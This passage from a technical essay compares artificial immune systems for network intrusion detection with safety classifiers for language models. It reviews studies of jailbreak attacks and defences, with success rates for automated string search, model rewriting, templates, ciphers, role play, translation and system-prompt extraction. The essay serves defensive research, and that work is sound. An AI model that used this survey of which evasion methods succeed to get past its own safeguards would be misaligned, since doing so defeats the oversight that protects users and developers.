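More detectors probably would not have made the system effective, either. Increasing the number from 100 to 1,000 raised detection of the four intrusions by four or five percentage points and false alarms by almost five. The detectors flagged normal connections nearly as often as intrusions, so a larger set might have reached 80 percent detection only by flagging most normal traffic too. The 12.6 percent false alarm rate is imprecise, since it represents about five of 38 connections, but nothing in the results suggests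 that the detectors could distinguish intrusions from normal traffic.

The estimate in years also depends on a slow program. Comparing 2.6 candidates with 154 connections on 33 fields takes about 13,000 simple comparisons. A computer of that time could do these in well under a second, so most of the 72 seconds must have been spent on other work.

### The reply from Forrest's group

Balthrop, Forrest and Glickman replied in *Revisiting LISYS* (2002) that 16 minutes of traffic was too little to characterise normal behaviour. They also objected to the jump from a threshold of 4 to one of 9, because a detector at the lower setting matches about 100,000 times as many strings. Each step in the threshold changes a detector's coverage tenfold with a ten-symbol alphabet but only about twofold with bits, so the choice of alphabet had made a sensitive setting much harder to tune. Testing two thresholds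 in one representation could not support a general verdict on negative selection, and a defender of the method could replace the r-contiguous rule and keep the rest.

These objections are sound, but they show only that Kim and Bentley had not proved their conclusion. Balthrop and colleagues did not try the intermediate thresholds on the 33-field data, or test any other method on self data with that many fields. Kim and Bentley had also anticipated the suggestion to use a new matching rule. They agreed that the r-contiguous rule was too simple, since signs of an intrusion often lie in fields far apart in the string. But they pointed out that any other rule would invalidate the formulas for choosing the number of detectors.

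The method does scale when the self contains few distinct patterns. In the six-computer network that Forrest's group used for its later tests, 15,000 connection packets contained only 131 different 49-bit strings. At each of three thresholds, 1,000 to 2,000 detectors gave nearly the maximum possible coverage. In *A Machine Learning Evaluation of an Artificial Immune System*, Glickman, Balthrop and Forrest (2003) then ran the full system on 62 days of traffic from a network of 17 machines. With 5,000 detectors, it flagged 61.4 percent of attack packets and raised 4.1 false alarms a day. A program that memorised the 860 different packets from the first 30 days and flagged everything else caught 97.7 percent of attack packets but raised 101.7 false alarms a day. The detectors were useful because they tolerated harmless new packets, which the memorising program flagged.

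A narrow self also limits what the system can detect. Balthrop and colleagues cite an informal survey suggesting that even a perfect detector restricted to these opening packets would catch at most about 40 percent of the common kinds of attack. A defender who wants to catch the rest has to widen the representation, and Kim and Bentley ran into problems with a wider one. The trade-off they pointed to is real, although their experiment is weak evidence about the number of years.

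### Detectors shaped as spheres

One response was to represent events with real numbers instead of strings. Gupta and Dasgupta (2021), in *Negative Selection Algorithm Research and Applications in the Last Decade*, describe the arrival of this method, real-valued negative selection, in the early 2000s as a breakthrough. It treats each event as a point in a space with one dimension per measurement, and each detector as a sphere that contains no self point. The program raises an alarm when a new event falls inside a sphere. In the first version, all spheres had the same radius. A later version, V-detector, varied the radius so that a few large spheres could cover the open regions and small ones could fill the gaps.

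In two dimensions this works well on paper, but the volume of a sphere behaves strangely as dimensions are added. A sphere of radius $R$ in $n$ dimensions has volume

$$V_n(R)=\frac{\pi^{n/2}}{\Gamma(n/2+1)}\,R^n,$$

where $\Gamma$ extends the factorial to fractions. If every measurement runs from 0 to 1, the largest sphere that fits inside the space has a radius of one half. It fills 79 percent of the space in two dimensions and 52 percent in three. In ten dimensions it fills about one part in 400, in 20 about one part in 41 million, and in 33, the number of fields that Kim and Bentley used, about one part in $5\times10^{15}$. Almost all of the space lies in the corners, where the sphere does not reach.

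Larger spheres that stick out of the space cover more of it, but they can't surround self efficiently. Suppose that no detector may come closer than a distance $\rho$ to a certain self point, and that the defender wants to cover all the points at distance $2\rho$. A sphere is convex, so it touches the forbidden zone from one side only, however large it is. It can cover at most a share $e^{-n/8}$ of those points, so the defender needs at least

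$$N \ge e^{\,n/8}$$

detectors around that one self point. This is only 4 in ten dimensions and 62 in 33, but about 270,000 in 100 dimensions. Real measurements often vary together, so the effective number of dimensions may be much lower than the number of fields. Even so, the exponential growth that the designers hoped to leave behind with strings returns in another form. Stibor (2006), in *On the Appropriateness of Negative Selection for Anomaly Detection*, gives a chapter of his dissertation to this limitation.

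Stibor set out to build an intrusion detector with negative selection, but wrote in his preface that his early euphoria had turned to disappointment. He complained that researchers compared each new version of the algorithm with earlier versions and never with established statistical methods, so he and his colleagues compared it with those methods.

*Is Negative Selection Appropriate for Anomaly Detection?* (Stibor, Mohr and colleagues, 2005) compared real-valued negative selection, which uses spherical detectors, with a one-class support vector machine, a standard method that fits a boundary around examples of a single category. The support vector machine needed only normal examples, but negative selection also needed anomalies to classify accurately, presumably because a defender has to decide how close a detector may come to self and can't check that choice without anomalies. That removes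 the main attraction of negative selection, that it didn't depend on knowing any attacks.

In a second comparison, *A Comparative Study of Real-Valued Negative Selection to Statistical Anomaly Detection Techniques* (Stibor, Timmis and Eckert, 2005) tested V-detector against statistical methods on the KDD data, a standard set of network connection records with many dimensions. V-detector's detection rate was not competitive, and whether it reliably finished running depended heavily on its settings.

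Gupta and Dasgupta are more favourable. They think negative selection handles nonlinear data better than most alternatives and can take less computing time than neural networks. However, much of the later work they review consists of better ways to place and size the spheres, often using a second algorithm, and several newer versions train on both normal and abnormal data.

### Is finding detectors inherently hard?

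Stibor also asked whether anyone could generate string detectors efficiently. D'haeseleer and colleagues had replaced random drawing with algorithms whose running time grew linearly with the number of self strings, but their time and memory still grew as $2^r$, where $r$ is the matching threshold. Every other algorithm that Stibor reviewed had a similar exponential term. For binary strings and a threshold of 64, $2^r$ is about $2\times10^{19}$.

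To explain the pattern, Stibor translated the search for detectors into a problem in logic. In the earlier example with self strings 0111 and 1110 and a threshold of 3, a permitted detector must differ from each self string somewhere in the first three positions and somewhere in the last three. If $x_i$ means that position $i$ holds a 1 and $\bar x_i$ that it holds a 0, the conditions are

$$(x_1\vee\bar x_2\vee\bar x_3)\wedge(\bar x_2\vee\bar x_3\vee\bar x_4)\wedge(\bar x_1\vee\bar x_2\vee\bar x_3)\wedge(\bar x_2\vee\bar x_3\vee x_4),$$

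where $\vee$ means "or" and $\wedge$ means "and". The first two brackets come from 0111 and the others from 1110. All four hold whenever the second or third position is 0, which gives the 12 permitted detectors found before.

Deciding whether any assignment satisfies a list of such conditions is the satisfiability problem. When Stibor wrote, no known algorithm solved every case with three or more terms per bracket in polynomial time (a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size). He took this as strong evidence that generating all the detectors needs at least about $2^r$ steps, but acknowledged that he had no proof.

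The translation shows that a fast method for satisfiability would also find detectors, but it doesn't prove that finding detectors is hard. That problem could still be much easier than satisfiability, because its brackets always involve neighbouring positions. Stibor noted that his result did not place the problem among the hardest of its kind. He returned to the question in *Foundations of r-contiguous Matching in Negative Selection for Anomaly Detection* (2009).

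### Detection without detectors

*Negative selection algorithms on strings with efficient training and linear-time classification* (Elberfeld and Textor, 2011) shows that a program can build an automaton from the self strings instead of generating detectors. An automaton is a simple machine that reads a string one symbol at a time and whose final state determines how the string is classified. This automaton classifies every string the same way the complete set of permitted detectors would.

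The idea is easiest to see with r-chunk detectors, which specify $r$ adjacent symbols at a fixed place and ignore the rest of the string. A complete set of these detectors flags a string exactly when one of the string's $r$-symbol windows does not occur at the same place in any self string. A program can therefore store the windows of the self strings, with their positions, and check whether a new string has a window that is not stored. With Hofmeyr's 3,763 training strings of 49 bits and a threshold of $r = 32$, the program stores at most about 68,000 windows, out of about 77 billion possible chunks. The r-contiguous rule needs a more elaborate construction, but the reduction is similar.

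Building the automaton takes time proportional to

$$N_S \cdot l \cdot r \cdot m,$$

where $N_S$ is the number of self strings and $l$ their length. Reading a new string takes time proportional to $l$. For 154 strings of 33 symbols, with ten symbols in the alphabet and a threshold of 9, the product is about 457,000. Even with a generous constant factor, a computer gets through that many steps in seconds, so the centuries in Kim and Bentley's estimate were a cost of listing detectors one by one. Stibor may still be right that listing all of them takes exponential time, since there can be exponentially many.

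The compressed form also lets Textor give each string an anomaly score by counting the permitted detectors that match it. The score is zero for every string in the training data. The defender can then move the alarm threshold to trade missed attacks against false alarms. For r-contiguous detectors, the count is still slow to compute on large files and alphabets, so he suggests a faster score, the length of the longest stretch on which the string agrees with any permitted detector, which often works about as well.

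Once computation was no longer an obstacle, researchers could test the method itself. In *A comparative study of negative selection based anomaly detection in sequence data*, Textor (2012) compared it on 14 real-world datasets with methods based on kernels, automata and the frequencies of short substrings. Negative selection did slightly better on average than any of them. Stibor's comparisons concerned spheres, so this result doesn't contradict them, but it does count against his blanket conclusion that negative selection is unsuitable for anomaly detection. For sequences, at least, the method's poor reputation came partly from programs that could use only a small sample of its detectors.

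The automaton gives the same results as a complete set of permitted detectors, so its miss rate falls only to the minimum set by the holes, which it doesn't remove. It doesn't reduce false alarms either, because a complete set flags every harmless event that a sample of those detectors would flag, and usually more. Textor's score can rank events by how unusual they are, but the operator still has to find out which unusual events are attacks.

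### What grows for a safety classifier

A safety classifier has no list of detectors to fill. Its developers fix its size before training, and it takes no longer to read an exchange after training on a million attacks than after training on a thousand. The growing costs come earlier, in finding attacks, labelling them and training on them. A rough sum is

$$C \approx F\,k\,(c_a+c_l)+C_{\text{train}},$$

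where $F$ is the number of attack families the classifier has to learn, $k$ the number of examples it needs from each, $c_a$ the cost of finding one successful attack, $c_l$ the cost of labelling it, and $C_{\text{train}}$ the cost of the training itself.

This sum grows in proportion to the number of families, which is far better than growing exponentially with the size of self. However, none of its terms is fixed. A better model may need fewer examples per family, attackers can add families, and successful attacks become harder to find as the classifier improves. Labeling takes little work when a red team disguises a known forbidden request in a new way, but it takes more for borderline requests, where somebody has to interpret the policy.

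### Compute for attack and defence

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) measured how some of these terms change with scale. They turned language models with 7.6 million to about 14 billion parameters into classifiers for tasks such as recognising spam or judging which of two answers is less harmful. They then attacked the classifiers by adding a short string to a message to change the classifier's verdict, either choosing the string at random or improving it step by step with an automated search.

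Increasing model size alone did not reliably protect against attacks. On the film review task, the strongest attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20 percent of the time against one with 12 billion parameters. On the spam task, a model more than 50 times as large as another was easier to fool. Giving attacks more compute raised their success rate smoothly across models and tasks.

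The researchers then trained the classifiers adversarially. In each round they attacked the current model, added 200 successful or attempted attacks to a pool, and trained on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from clean data. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from above 90 percent to below 20 percent, and further rounds brought models of every size below 5 percent. Larger models needed fewer rounds, and therefore fewer attack examples, to reach a given level of robustness, but they needed more compute because each round used more. In the rough sum, increasing model size lowers $k$ and raises $C_{\text{train}}$.

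To compare the two sides, Howe and colleagues plotted the attack compute $A$ that achieves a 2 percent success rate against the compute $D$ spent on adversarial training. For a model of given size, the relation was roughly

$$A \propto D^{\,s},\qquad s<1.$$

If $s$ were 0.5, for example, a defender who used four times as much compute would force the attacker to use only twice as much. At every model size studied, doubling compute helped the attacker more than the defender. But the whole curve shifted in the defender's favour as models grew, and if that continues, attacking a large enough model will take more compute than defending it. This prediction extrapolates from one training method and a few automated attacks. The researchers note that more efficient ways of finding training attacks could change the slope.

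The absolute amounts of compute, which the slope doesn't give, can look better for the defender. In one of the spam tests, adversarial training that used 0.001 percent of a model's original training compute reduced the success rate of one attack from 50 percent to under 10 percent. That attack used a tenth as much compute on a single message as the defender used for all the adversarial training. The defender also trains once for all attackers. However, these attacks optimised a new string for every message, whereas an attacker with a universal jailbreak can spread the effort of finding it over many requests.

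### Cheap attacks

Compute requirements also protect a model only against attackers who need a lot of compute. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) estimated how many arithmetic operations different attacks on language models take. The attacks targeted the models' own refusals, with no separate classifier in front. The table compares two versions of Qwen2.5. It gives the average number of operations, in trillions, by the time half the attacks have succeeded, and the success rates for ten attempts.

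| Attack | Cost, 0.5 billion parameters | Cost, 7 billion | Success, 0.5 billion | Success, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated search for a string | 20.0 | 399.7 | 99% | 73% |
| Rewriting by another model | 15.5 | 38.9 | 99% | 97% |
| Ready-made templates | 8.2 | 22.8 | 99% | 94% |

The automated search cost 20 times as much on the larger model, mostly because it runs the model repeatedly and the larger model has 14 times as many parameters. The number of search steps rose much less. The templates cost only 2.8 times as much and worked almost as well as before. An attacker who can choose between the two methods will use the templates, so the twentyfold increase offers little protection. An attacker can also run the search on a small open model and try the result on a larger one. This succeeded 15 percent of the time in testing, and more searching did not raise that rate.

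More training did not always help either. Ehghaghi and colleagues followed the model Tulu 3 through its successive stages of training. Templates succeeded half the time after the first stage, in which the model learned from example answers, and 90 percent of the time after two further stages, which rewarded preferred and then verifiably correct answers. The researchers also compared the model Qwen3-4B with a version given extra safety training on adversarial prompts in ordinary language. The attack success rate fell from 98 to 75 percent when another model rewrote the prompt, but rose from 36 to 67 percent for strings found by automated search, which look nothing like ordinary language.

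The protection also varied by subject. A successful template attack on the safety-trained model took about five times as much compute for harassment as for cybercrime. For cybercrime and illegal activities, an attacker got more harmful answers per unit of compute from the safety-trained model than from the model without the extra training. The researchers suspect that the training data covered some kinds of harm much more thoroughly than others. If so, the total amount of adversarial training is a poor guide to safety, because a developer can double it without improving protection in the weakest subject.

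### Counting families

The number of attack families matters most for attacks nobody has seen, and it depends on which attacks the classifier treats as similar. Howe and colleagues trained classifiers on attack strings at the end of a message, then tested them with the strings in other positions. When the string stood 90 percent of the way through the message, large models kept most of their robustness and small ones kept less. When it stood at the beginning, no model was reliably robust, though the researchers ran that test only once because of its cost. A person would probably put all three positions in the same family, but strings at the beginning were a new family for these classifiers, and the larger models' advantage did not extend to it.

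Howe's group could have generated examples for the new position automatically. Human red-teamers are much slower. At the pace of the participants who attacked Cunningham and colleagues' two-stage cascade, one person would need about 16 years of full-time work to find a thousand high-risk vulnerabilities. Once somebody has found an attack, language models can write variations on it with little effort, so most of the effort of covering a new family of attacks goes into finding the first few examples.

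## Generalising from known attacks to new ones

How much protection a classifier gains from training on known attacks depends on how the next attack differs from them. There are four levels of novelty:

- *New wording*: the trick and the subject stay the same, but the text changes.
- *New topic*: the attacker applies a known trick to a subject that the training examples did not include, though it belongs to a kind of harm the classifier is meant to catch.
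- *New attack family*: the trick itself is missing from the training data.
- *New kind of harm*: nobody has told the classifier to flag this sort of content, with or without a trick.

When a study reports success on "unseen" attacks, "unseen" may mean any of these. The boundaries depend partly on the classifier. For example, a second cipher is a new family of attack for a classifier that can read only the first.

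### Breeding detectors from known attacks

Negative selection uses no attacks, so every attack is equally new to it. Clonal selection does learn from attacks. Kim and Bentley, in *Towards an Artificial Immune System for Network Intrusion Detection*, a second paper from 2001, describe a program that combines the two. Its detectors are rules, such as "flag the connection if it uses one of these two protocols and this measurement is below 10". The program works as follows:

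1. It creates 300 random rules.
2. It draws a random sample of the rules and one known attack. The rules in the sample that match the attack share one point. It repeats this contest about three times for every rule.
3. It combines and mutates pairs of high-scoring rules to make new ones.
4. It discards any new rule that matches a self example.
5. It replaces the low-scoring rules with the new ones and returns to step 2, for up to 50 generations.

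The sample size in step 2 controls how general the rules become. In a sample of one, rules don't compete, so a rule that matches many attacks always outscores a specialist, and general rules come to dominate. In a larger sample, general rules have to share the points for common attacks, while a specialist gets the whole point for a rare attack that only it matches.

Kim and Bentley tested the program on three small public datasets, because they considered network traffic too vast for this kind of test. In one, benign breast tumours were self and malignant ones were nonself. In another, the program had to distinguish the voting records of Republican politicians from those of Democrats.

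| Rules per sample | Malignant tumours detected | False positives | Other party's records detected | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.5% | 5.0% | 79.4% | 2.4% |
| 10 | 95.7% | 5.4% | 92.5% | 3.6% |
| 240 | 96.5% | 10.0% | 95.6% | 7.1% |

Larger samples preserved more specialists, but some of these fitted oddities in the training data, so false positives rose too. Step 4 ensured that the final rules flagged none of the self examples the program had, but the rules still flagged up to 10 percent of new ones.

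These results are respectable, but the test attacks were hardly new. Kim and Bentley trained on nine tenths of the records and tested on the remaining tenth, which came from the same population, so the test attacks differed from the training attacks by the equivalent of new wording at most. The program also needs labelled attacks from the start, and Kim and Bentley presented it as a way to build a detector of known misuse.

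### How far memory reaches

The memory detectors in Hofmeyr and Forrest's network system needed fewer matches than ordinary ones to raise an alarm. A simple calculation shows which later attacks they can help with. Suppose that a detector matched an attack on a run of exactly $r$ bits, and that a later attack differs from the old one in each bit with probability $q$. The detector still matches on the same run with probability

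$$(1-q)^r.$$

Hofmeyr set the matching threshold at 12 contiguous bits. If a new attack differs from a known one in 5 percent of its bits, the detector for the known attack has at least a 54 percent chance of matching it. If 20 percent of the bits differ, that minimum falls to about 7 percent. For an unrelated attack, the remembered detector is no better than a random one, which matches about one string in 200.

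Clonal selection extends coverage slightly beyond known attacks, because the mutated copies of a detector match strings near the original attack. It can't cover an attack that has nothing in common with the old one in the representation the detectors use. The body has the same limitation, because clonal selection and memory start only after some receptor in its random repertoire has matched.

### Similar text and similar meaning

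A safety classifier usually starts from a language model already trained on a vast amount of text, rather than from a random repertoire. This pretraining is the strongest reason to expect it to generalise better than an artificial immune system.

The r-contiguous rule compares symbols position by position. If someone adds a letter at the start of a sentence, every later letter moves along by one, and the rule may find no agreement between two sentences that a reader would call identical. A translation has almost nothing in common with the original by this measure. A language model instead turns each text $x$ into a list of numbers $h(x)$, and a common measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two such lists:

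$$\cos(x,y)=\frac{h(x)\cdot h(y)}{\lVert h(x)\rVert\,\lVert h(y)\rVert}.$$

Paraphrases and translations tend to get high similarity scores, because the model has learned many ways of expressing the same thing. But the measure mixes several kinds of similarity. A student's question about a poison and a poisoner's question may score as more similar to each other than either does to the poisoner's question written in code.

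*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) comes close to directly testing surface similarity against learned similarity. In its scenario, a developer discovers a jailbreak after it has succeeded and wants to block similar attacks quickly. The developer has one example from each of six attack strategies. A language model writes up to 1,000 imitations for each strategy, aimed at other harmful requests, and the defence learns from these.

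One defence that Peng and colleagues tested used regular expressions (patterns of characters). Another fine-tuned a guard model, a language model already trained to recognise harmful prompts. Given one example of each attack strategy, both defences cut the success of further attacks of the same form more than fifteenfold. Peng and colleagues then altered the attacks, for instance by changing the encoding or adding a layer of disguise. This weakened the regular expressions much more than the fine-tuned guard model.

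The guard reduced the success rate of attacks of the same form by a factor of more than 240, and that of the altered ones by a factor of more than 15. Across both test sets, attacks on the fine-tuned guard succeeded 12 percent of the time without the imitations and about 1.3 percent of the time with all of them.

Learned similarity can reach further than surface similarity, but it doesn't always. A third defence, which trained a simple classifier on a language model's numerical summaries of the prompts, also deteriorated badly on the altered attacks. The guard model could already recognise harmful requests before it was fine-tuned, so it may mainly have had to learn to recognise them when disguised.

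The test requests differed from the training requests, but the guard had an example of every attack strategy in the test. The result is therefore evidence about new wording and, to some extent, new topics, but not about new families of attack. The attacks were also fixed in advance, and Peng and colleagues warn that someone who knew how the response worked might design attacks to evade it. They add that responding quickly is a poor defence where a single harmful answer can do great damage.

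### The first constitutional classifiers

A developer can try to write training examples before a jailbreak succeeds. Sharma and colleagues did this on a large scale. Their constitution for chemical weapons forbids material on acquiring, producing and delivering certain chemicals, and permits topics such as school chemistry and the safe storage of cleaning products. A language model without safety training wrote requests in each category, then harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model filtered out accidental refusals.

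The researchers then multiplied the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, often combining these methods. Automated red-teaming added more attacks, including long and multi-turn ones. The researchers also included harmless requests written by contractors.

They trained the input classifier to flag forbidden requests, and also attempts to set up a code that would make the answer unreadable without the prompt. The output classifier had to estimate, at each token, whether the complete answer would be harmful. Its prediction at token $t$ was

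$$p_t=(1-\omega)\,\sigma(z_t)+\omega\max_{\tau\le t}\sigma(z_\tau),$$

where $z_t$ is the raw score at that token. The weight $\omega$ rose from 0 to 1 during the first three quarters of training. At first the classifier learned from its score at every token, which made training stable. Later it learned from its highest score so far, as in real use, where the system can't take back a decision to stop an answer.

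To test new attacks, Sharma and colleagues disguised ten questions about chemical weapons with combinations of techniques. In 5,681 of the attempts, they used only techniques that their training augmentation had left out. Some of these techniques were entirely new, and others targeted systems with classifiers. The blog post that accompanied the paper reports that 86 percent of 10,000 synthetic attacks succeeded against the model alone and 4.4 percent against the guarded model.

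This is some of the better evidence that training on known attacks helps against new families of attack. Performance on the held-out set also tended to improve with larger classifiers, more training data and more kinds of augmentation. For input classifiers, the gap in performance between familiar and held-out attacks shrank as the classifier grew.

However, the test was easier than it sounds. Sharma and colleagues used their collection of jailbreaks to choose the alarm thresholds, so the test was not wholly independent of the design. They also point out that the held-out attacks were not necessarily new to the output classifier. A prompt in an unfamiliar disguise can still produce an ordinary harmful answer, which the classifier has learned to recognise. Output classifiers did better on the held-out set than on the familiar one. The researchers suspect that the unusual attacks also made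 the guarded model's answers worse, and therefore more suspicious.

The output classifier's advantage still gives real protection. An attacker can disguise a request in many ways, but the answer has to contain the forbidden information in some usable form. A defence that checks answers can therefore stop some new families of attack without learning how they work, because the answers they produce resemble ones it already recognises.

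With the classifiers, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 real conversations. The increase was not statistically significant, although it was more noticeable for questions about chemistry. Running the classifiers added 23.7 percent to the cost of running the model.

### The bounty and the public demonstration

The held-out attacks came from a fixed collection, but attackers can keep searching until they find something that works. Before building the system in these tests, Sharma and colleagues had offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak against a prototype. They invited 405 people, and about 183 actively took part. The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90 percent interval 3,242 to 7,417) on ten forbidden questions.

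None of the 113 reports that participants submitted got all ten questions answered, even with half the detail an unguarded model would give. The most successful participant got six answers in full detail, using several attacks. In many of the best reports, participants exploited the marking scheme more than the classifiers, by making a question sound harmless or drawing out very long answers.

The prototype also refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic, so its success is weak evidence about a system people would want to use. A public demonstration in February 2025 went less well. It posed eight questions about chemical weapons, and 339 participants got past at least one. They spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 exchanges.

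Nobody cleared all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Sharma and colleagues judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak and another a borderline one. The demonstration was easier than a real attack in some respects, because participants learned immediately from an automatic grader whether an answer was good enough, and the developers left the classifiers unchanged throughout.

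The most successful strategies used ciphers and encodings, role play, substitute words, and instructions slipped into other material. These are all old kinds of attack, and a new version or combination of them was apparently enough. In the automated test, no single disguise had got answers to all ten questions, but a determined person needs to find only one that does. Cunningham and colleagues' later systems read both sides of an exchange, partly in response to the disguised answers.

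### Holding out whole families

A stricter test trains the classifier on data with every example of one attack family removed, then tests it on that family. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) did this for each of four families. The attacks were attempts to make a model reveal its system prompt, the instructions that a developer gives it before the conversation starts. The detector, AdvGuard, caught 99.98 percent of attacks from the omitted families and raised no false alarms.

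That is close to perfect, and it disproves any general claim that a classifier cannot generalise to a new family. But the attacks in all four families aim to extract the hidden instructions. A detector can learn to recognise a request for those instructions regardless of the trick used, and a new family then contains little that is new to it. Jailbreaks in general have many different goals. The absence of false alarms also gives only a rough estimate of the false positive rate, because each test had about 1,000 harmless prompts. A classifier with a true false positive rate of 0.3 percent would still produce no alarms on 1,000 prompts about one time in 20, and it would refuse several times as much ordinary traffic as the systems Cunningham and colleagues built.

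General-purpose guard models do worse on unfamiliar prompts. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compared their accuracy on public test sets with that on novel prompts.

| Guard model | Public test sets | Novel prompts | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | −57.2 |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 64.8% | 24.1% | −40.6 |

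Qwen3Guard-8B had the best score on the public sets. A third model, Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, lost only 6.5 points. The largest drop may have occurred because the public test prompts, or close copies of them, were in the model's training data. If so, the score of 91.0 percent partly measured memorisation of those prompts.

The novel prompts may have differed from the public ones in wording, topic, trick and difficulty at once, so it's unclear which of these caused the drop. The range from 6.5 to 57.2 points shows that generalisation depends heavily on how developers train a guard. It also means that a high score on a public test set is weak evidence of how well a guard will handle new attacks, even ones that only reword known attacks.

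A good result against one family of attacks can also be misleading. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tested several safeguards against two automated attack methods. One used a genetic search, which mutates and recombines prompts, and the other had a language model write the attacks. Against one guard model, the genetic search succeeded in 3 percent of 300 attempts and the language model in 19 percent. The language model used a median of 24 candidate prompts per forbidden behaviour, compared with 720 for the genetic search.

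Only 3 of the 300 attempts succeeded with both methods, while 55 succeeded only with the language model. A developer who had tested only with the genetic search would have picked this guard as the best safeguard in the set, although its performance depended the most on the choice of attack. The experiment did not control what the guard had trained on, so neither family of attacks was strictly held out, but a red team that uses only one method could misjudge a safeguard in the same way.

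### Clonal selection for images

Some recent defences borrow directly from immunology. *RAILS* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) applies clonal selection to defend image classifiers against attackers who slightly change a picture's pixels so that the classifier mislabels it. For each new picture, the program finds the most similar training pictures in every class. It then breeds from them for several generations, mixing and mutating pixels and favouring the offspring most similar to the new picture. The top 5 percent vote on the label, and the program can keep the top 25 percent as memory.

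Starting with equal numbers from every class prevents the attack from deciding the outcome at the first step. On a standard set of small photographs, the program labelled 52.0 percent of attacked pictures correctly under a common strong attack, compared with 32.6 percent for an adversarially trained network. It did somewhat worse than the network on unaltered pictures, labelling 82.0 percent correctly compared with 87.3 percent.

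Wang and colleagues tried eight attacks, one of which they customised to target the step that finds similar pictures. Under that attack, the program's accuracy was 45.5 percent, still higher than the network's 34.2 percent. Customising an attack is better practice than testing only with ready-made ones, but this one did not target the breeding step that follows. In a separate test, removing the breeding step lowered accuracy under attack only from 59.2 to 55.7 percent.

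The evidence for memory is weaker. The researchers generated 3,000 memory examples from pictures of handwritten digits and added them to the training data of a simpler classifier. Its accuracy on 1,000 other attacked digits rose from 68.3 to 70.6 percent. That is 23 more pictures classified correctly, and some of the gain may be due to chance. The test pictures were also digits, so the experiment is equivalent to testing a safety classifier on new wording.

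In another experiment, the program chose its starting candidates for a picture of a cat and then had to use them on a picture of a deer. It never reached a good match. Similarly, B cells from mice that the researchers had immunised with one protein failed to adapt to a very different one. The comparison with biology holds here, and it is evidence against broad protection.

### Learning from attacks during use

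*Test-Time Immunization* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way for a language model to learn from attacks as they arrive. After each answer, a small detector reads the model's internal activity and estimates whether a jailbreak has succeeded. If it detects one, the system stores the prompt with a refusal and trains the model on the pair, along with ordinary questions so that the model does not start refusing everything. The training changes only layers after the one the detector reads, so it does not disturb the detector.

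Two of the attacks hid forbidden requests in pictures. Against one model, both worked almost every time before the defence began to learn. With the defence, they succeeded about 1 percent of the time overall and never in the second half of the test. The defence needed fewer than ten examples of the simpler attack to learn to block it. These results show the defence working as immune memory should, against repeats of attacks it had already seen.

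Yu and colleagues also checked whether learning from one picture attack protected against the other, with further learning switched off.

| The model learned from | Tested on | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The simpler attack | The more complex attack | 99.8% | 84.3% |
| The more complex attack | The simpler attack | 100% | 0% |

This does test a new family of attacks, although the two attacks are related. Whether training on one protects against the other depends entirely on which one is used for training. The researchers suggest that protection carries over from complex attacks to simple ones, which is plausible, but two attacks are too few to establish it. The model may also have learned to refuse any picture that contains text. The harmless questions in the test came with ordinary photographs, so they might not have revealed this.

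Every family of attacks was new to the detector, because its training data contained only undisguised harmful requests. When an attack filled the prompt with examples of harmful answers, a version of the detector without further learning caught 98.9 percent of successful attacks on Llama 2 but 18.2 percent on Llama 3. Yu and colleagues think the length of the Llama 3 attacks caused the lower rate. Those attacks averaged 3,061 tokens, while the instructions in the detector's training data averaged 13. But once the whole system was learning, attacks on Llama 3 succeeded only 1 percent of the time, because the model learned from the few attacks the detector caught to refuse the rest. All the attacks were existing methods, and none was designed to exploit the model's learning from its users.

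### A memory of past prompts

*Immunity Memory-Based Jailbreak Detection* (Leng, Zhang and Zhang, 2025) describes a system that stores the internal activity past prompts produced in a language model. When a new prompt arrives, the system finds the most similar stored attacks and the most similar stored harmless prompts, averages each group, and labels the prompt by whichever average is closer in cosine similarity. Two further language-model agents then simulate an answer and review it, and the system adds the result to its memory.

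Leng and colleagues tested six existing attack methods. They also switched off parts of the system one at a time, which shows what memory contributes. The table gives the accuracy on attacks against Llama 2.

| Attack | Memory alone | Agents alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated search for a string | 76% | 93% | 99% |
| Automatically written scenarios | 95% | 96% | 98% |
| Rewriting by another model | 72% | 57% | 76% |
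| Splitting the request into parts | 55% | 75% | 65% |
| A standard text encoding | 0% | 88% | 60% |
| Translation into Zulu | 3% | 16% | 19% |

Memory alone did well on attacks written mostly in readable English but failed on encoded and translated ones. A model that reads little Zulu does not recognise a Zulu translation as a rewording of a known attack, as a Zulu reader would. The similarities a model can detect depend on what it has learned, so stronger models should do better on these attacks.

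Adding memory to the agents raised accuracy on four of the attacks and lowered it on the other two, including a fall from 88 to 60 percent on the encoded prompts. The agents receive the memory's classification, so a confident match with past harmless prompts may have led them to withdraw a correct alarm. Memory can therefore make new attacks harder to detect.

These test sets seem to contain only attacks, judging by how the accuracy figures relate to the paper's other score. If so, a system that flagged everything would get 100 percent accuracy. Leng and colleagues tested harmless prompts separately and report few false alarms. They also report about 85 percent accuracy on a collection of real jailbreaks that were new to the system. But they do not describe keeping a whole attack family out of the memory, or letting an attacker tune prompts against the system.

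### Harms that nobody listed

All these tests concern harms that the developers had already decided to forbid. A classifier trained to catch one kind of harm may not catch a new kind, as the chemical-weapons classifiers show. Sharma and colleagues wanted these classifiers to flag chemical weapons and leave everything else to other safeguards, so their list of content to treat as harmless includes counterfeiting money, writing a computer virus and running a Ponzi scheme. Training of this kind teaches the classifier to let other harms through, and more red-teaming for chemical weapons would not change that.

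The method transfers to new harms more easily than the trained classifier does. Sharma and colleagues used it with two constitutions, one covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and the other covering only chemical weapons. To cover another harm, developers can write new rules and have a language model produce new examples, without waiting for real attacks. But somebody has to think of the harm first. Negative selection does not require this, although it produces many false alarms.

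## Adversaries who adapt

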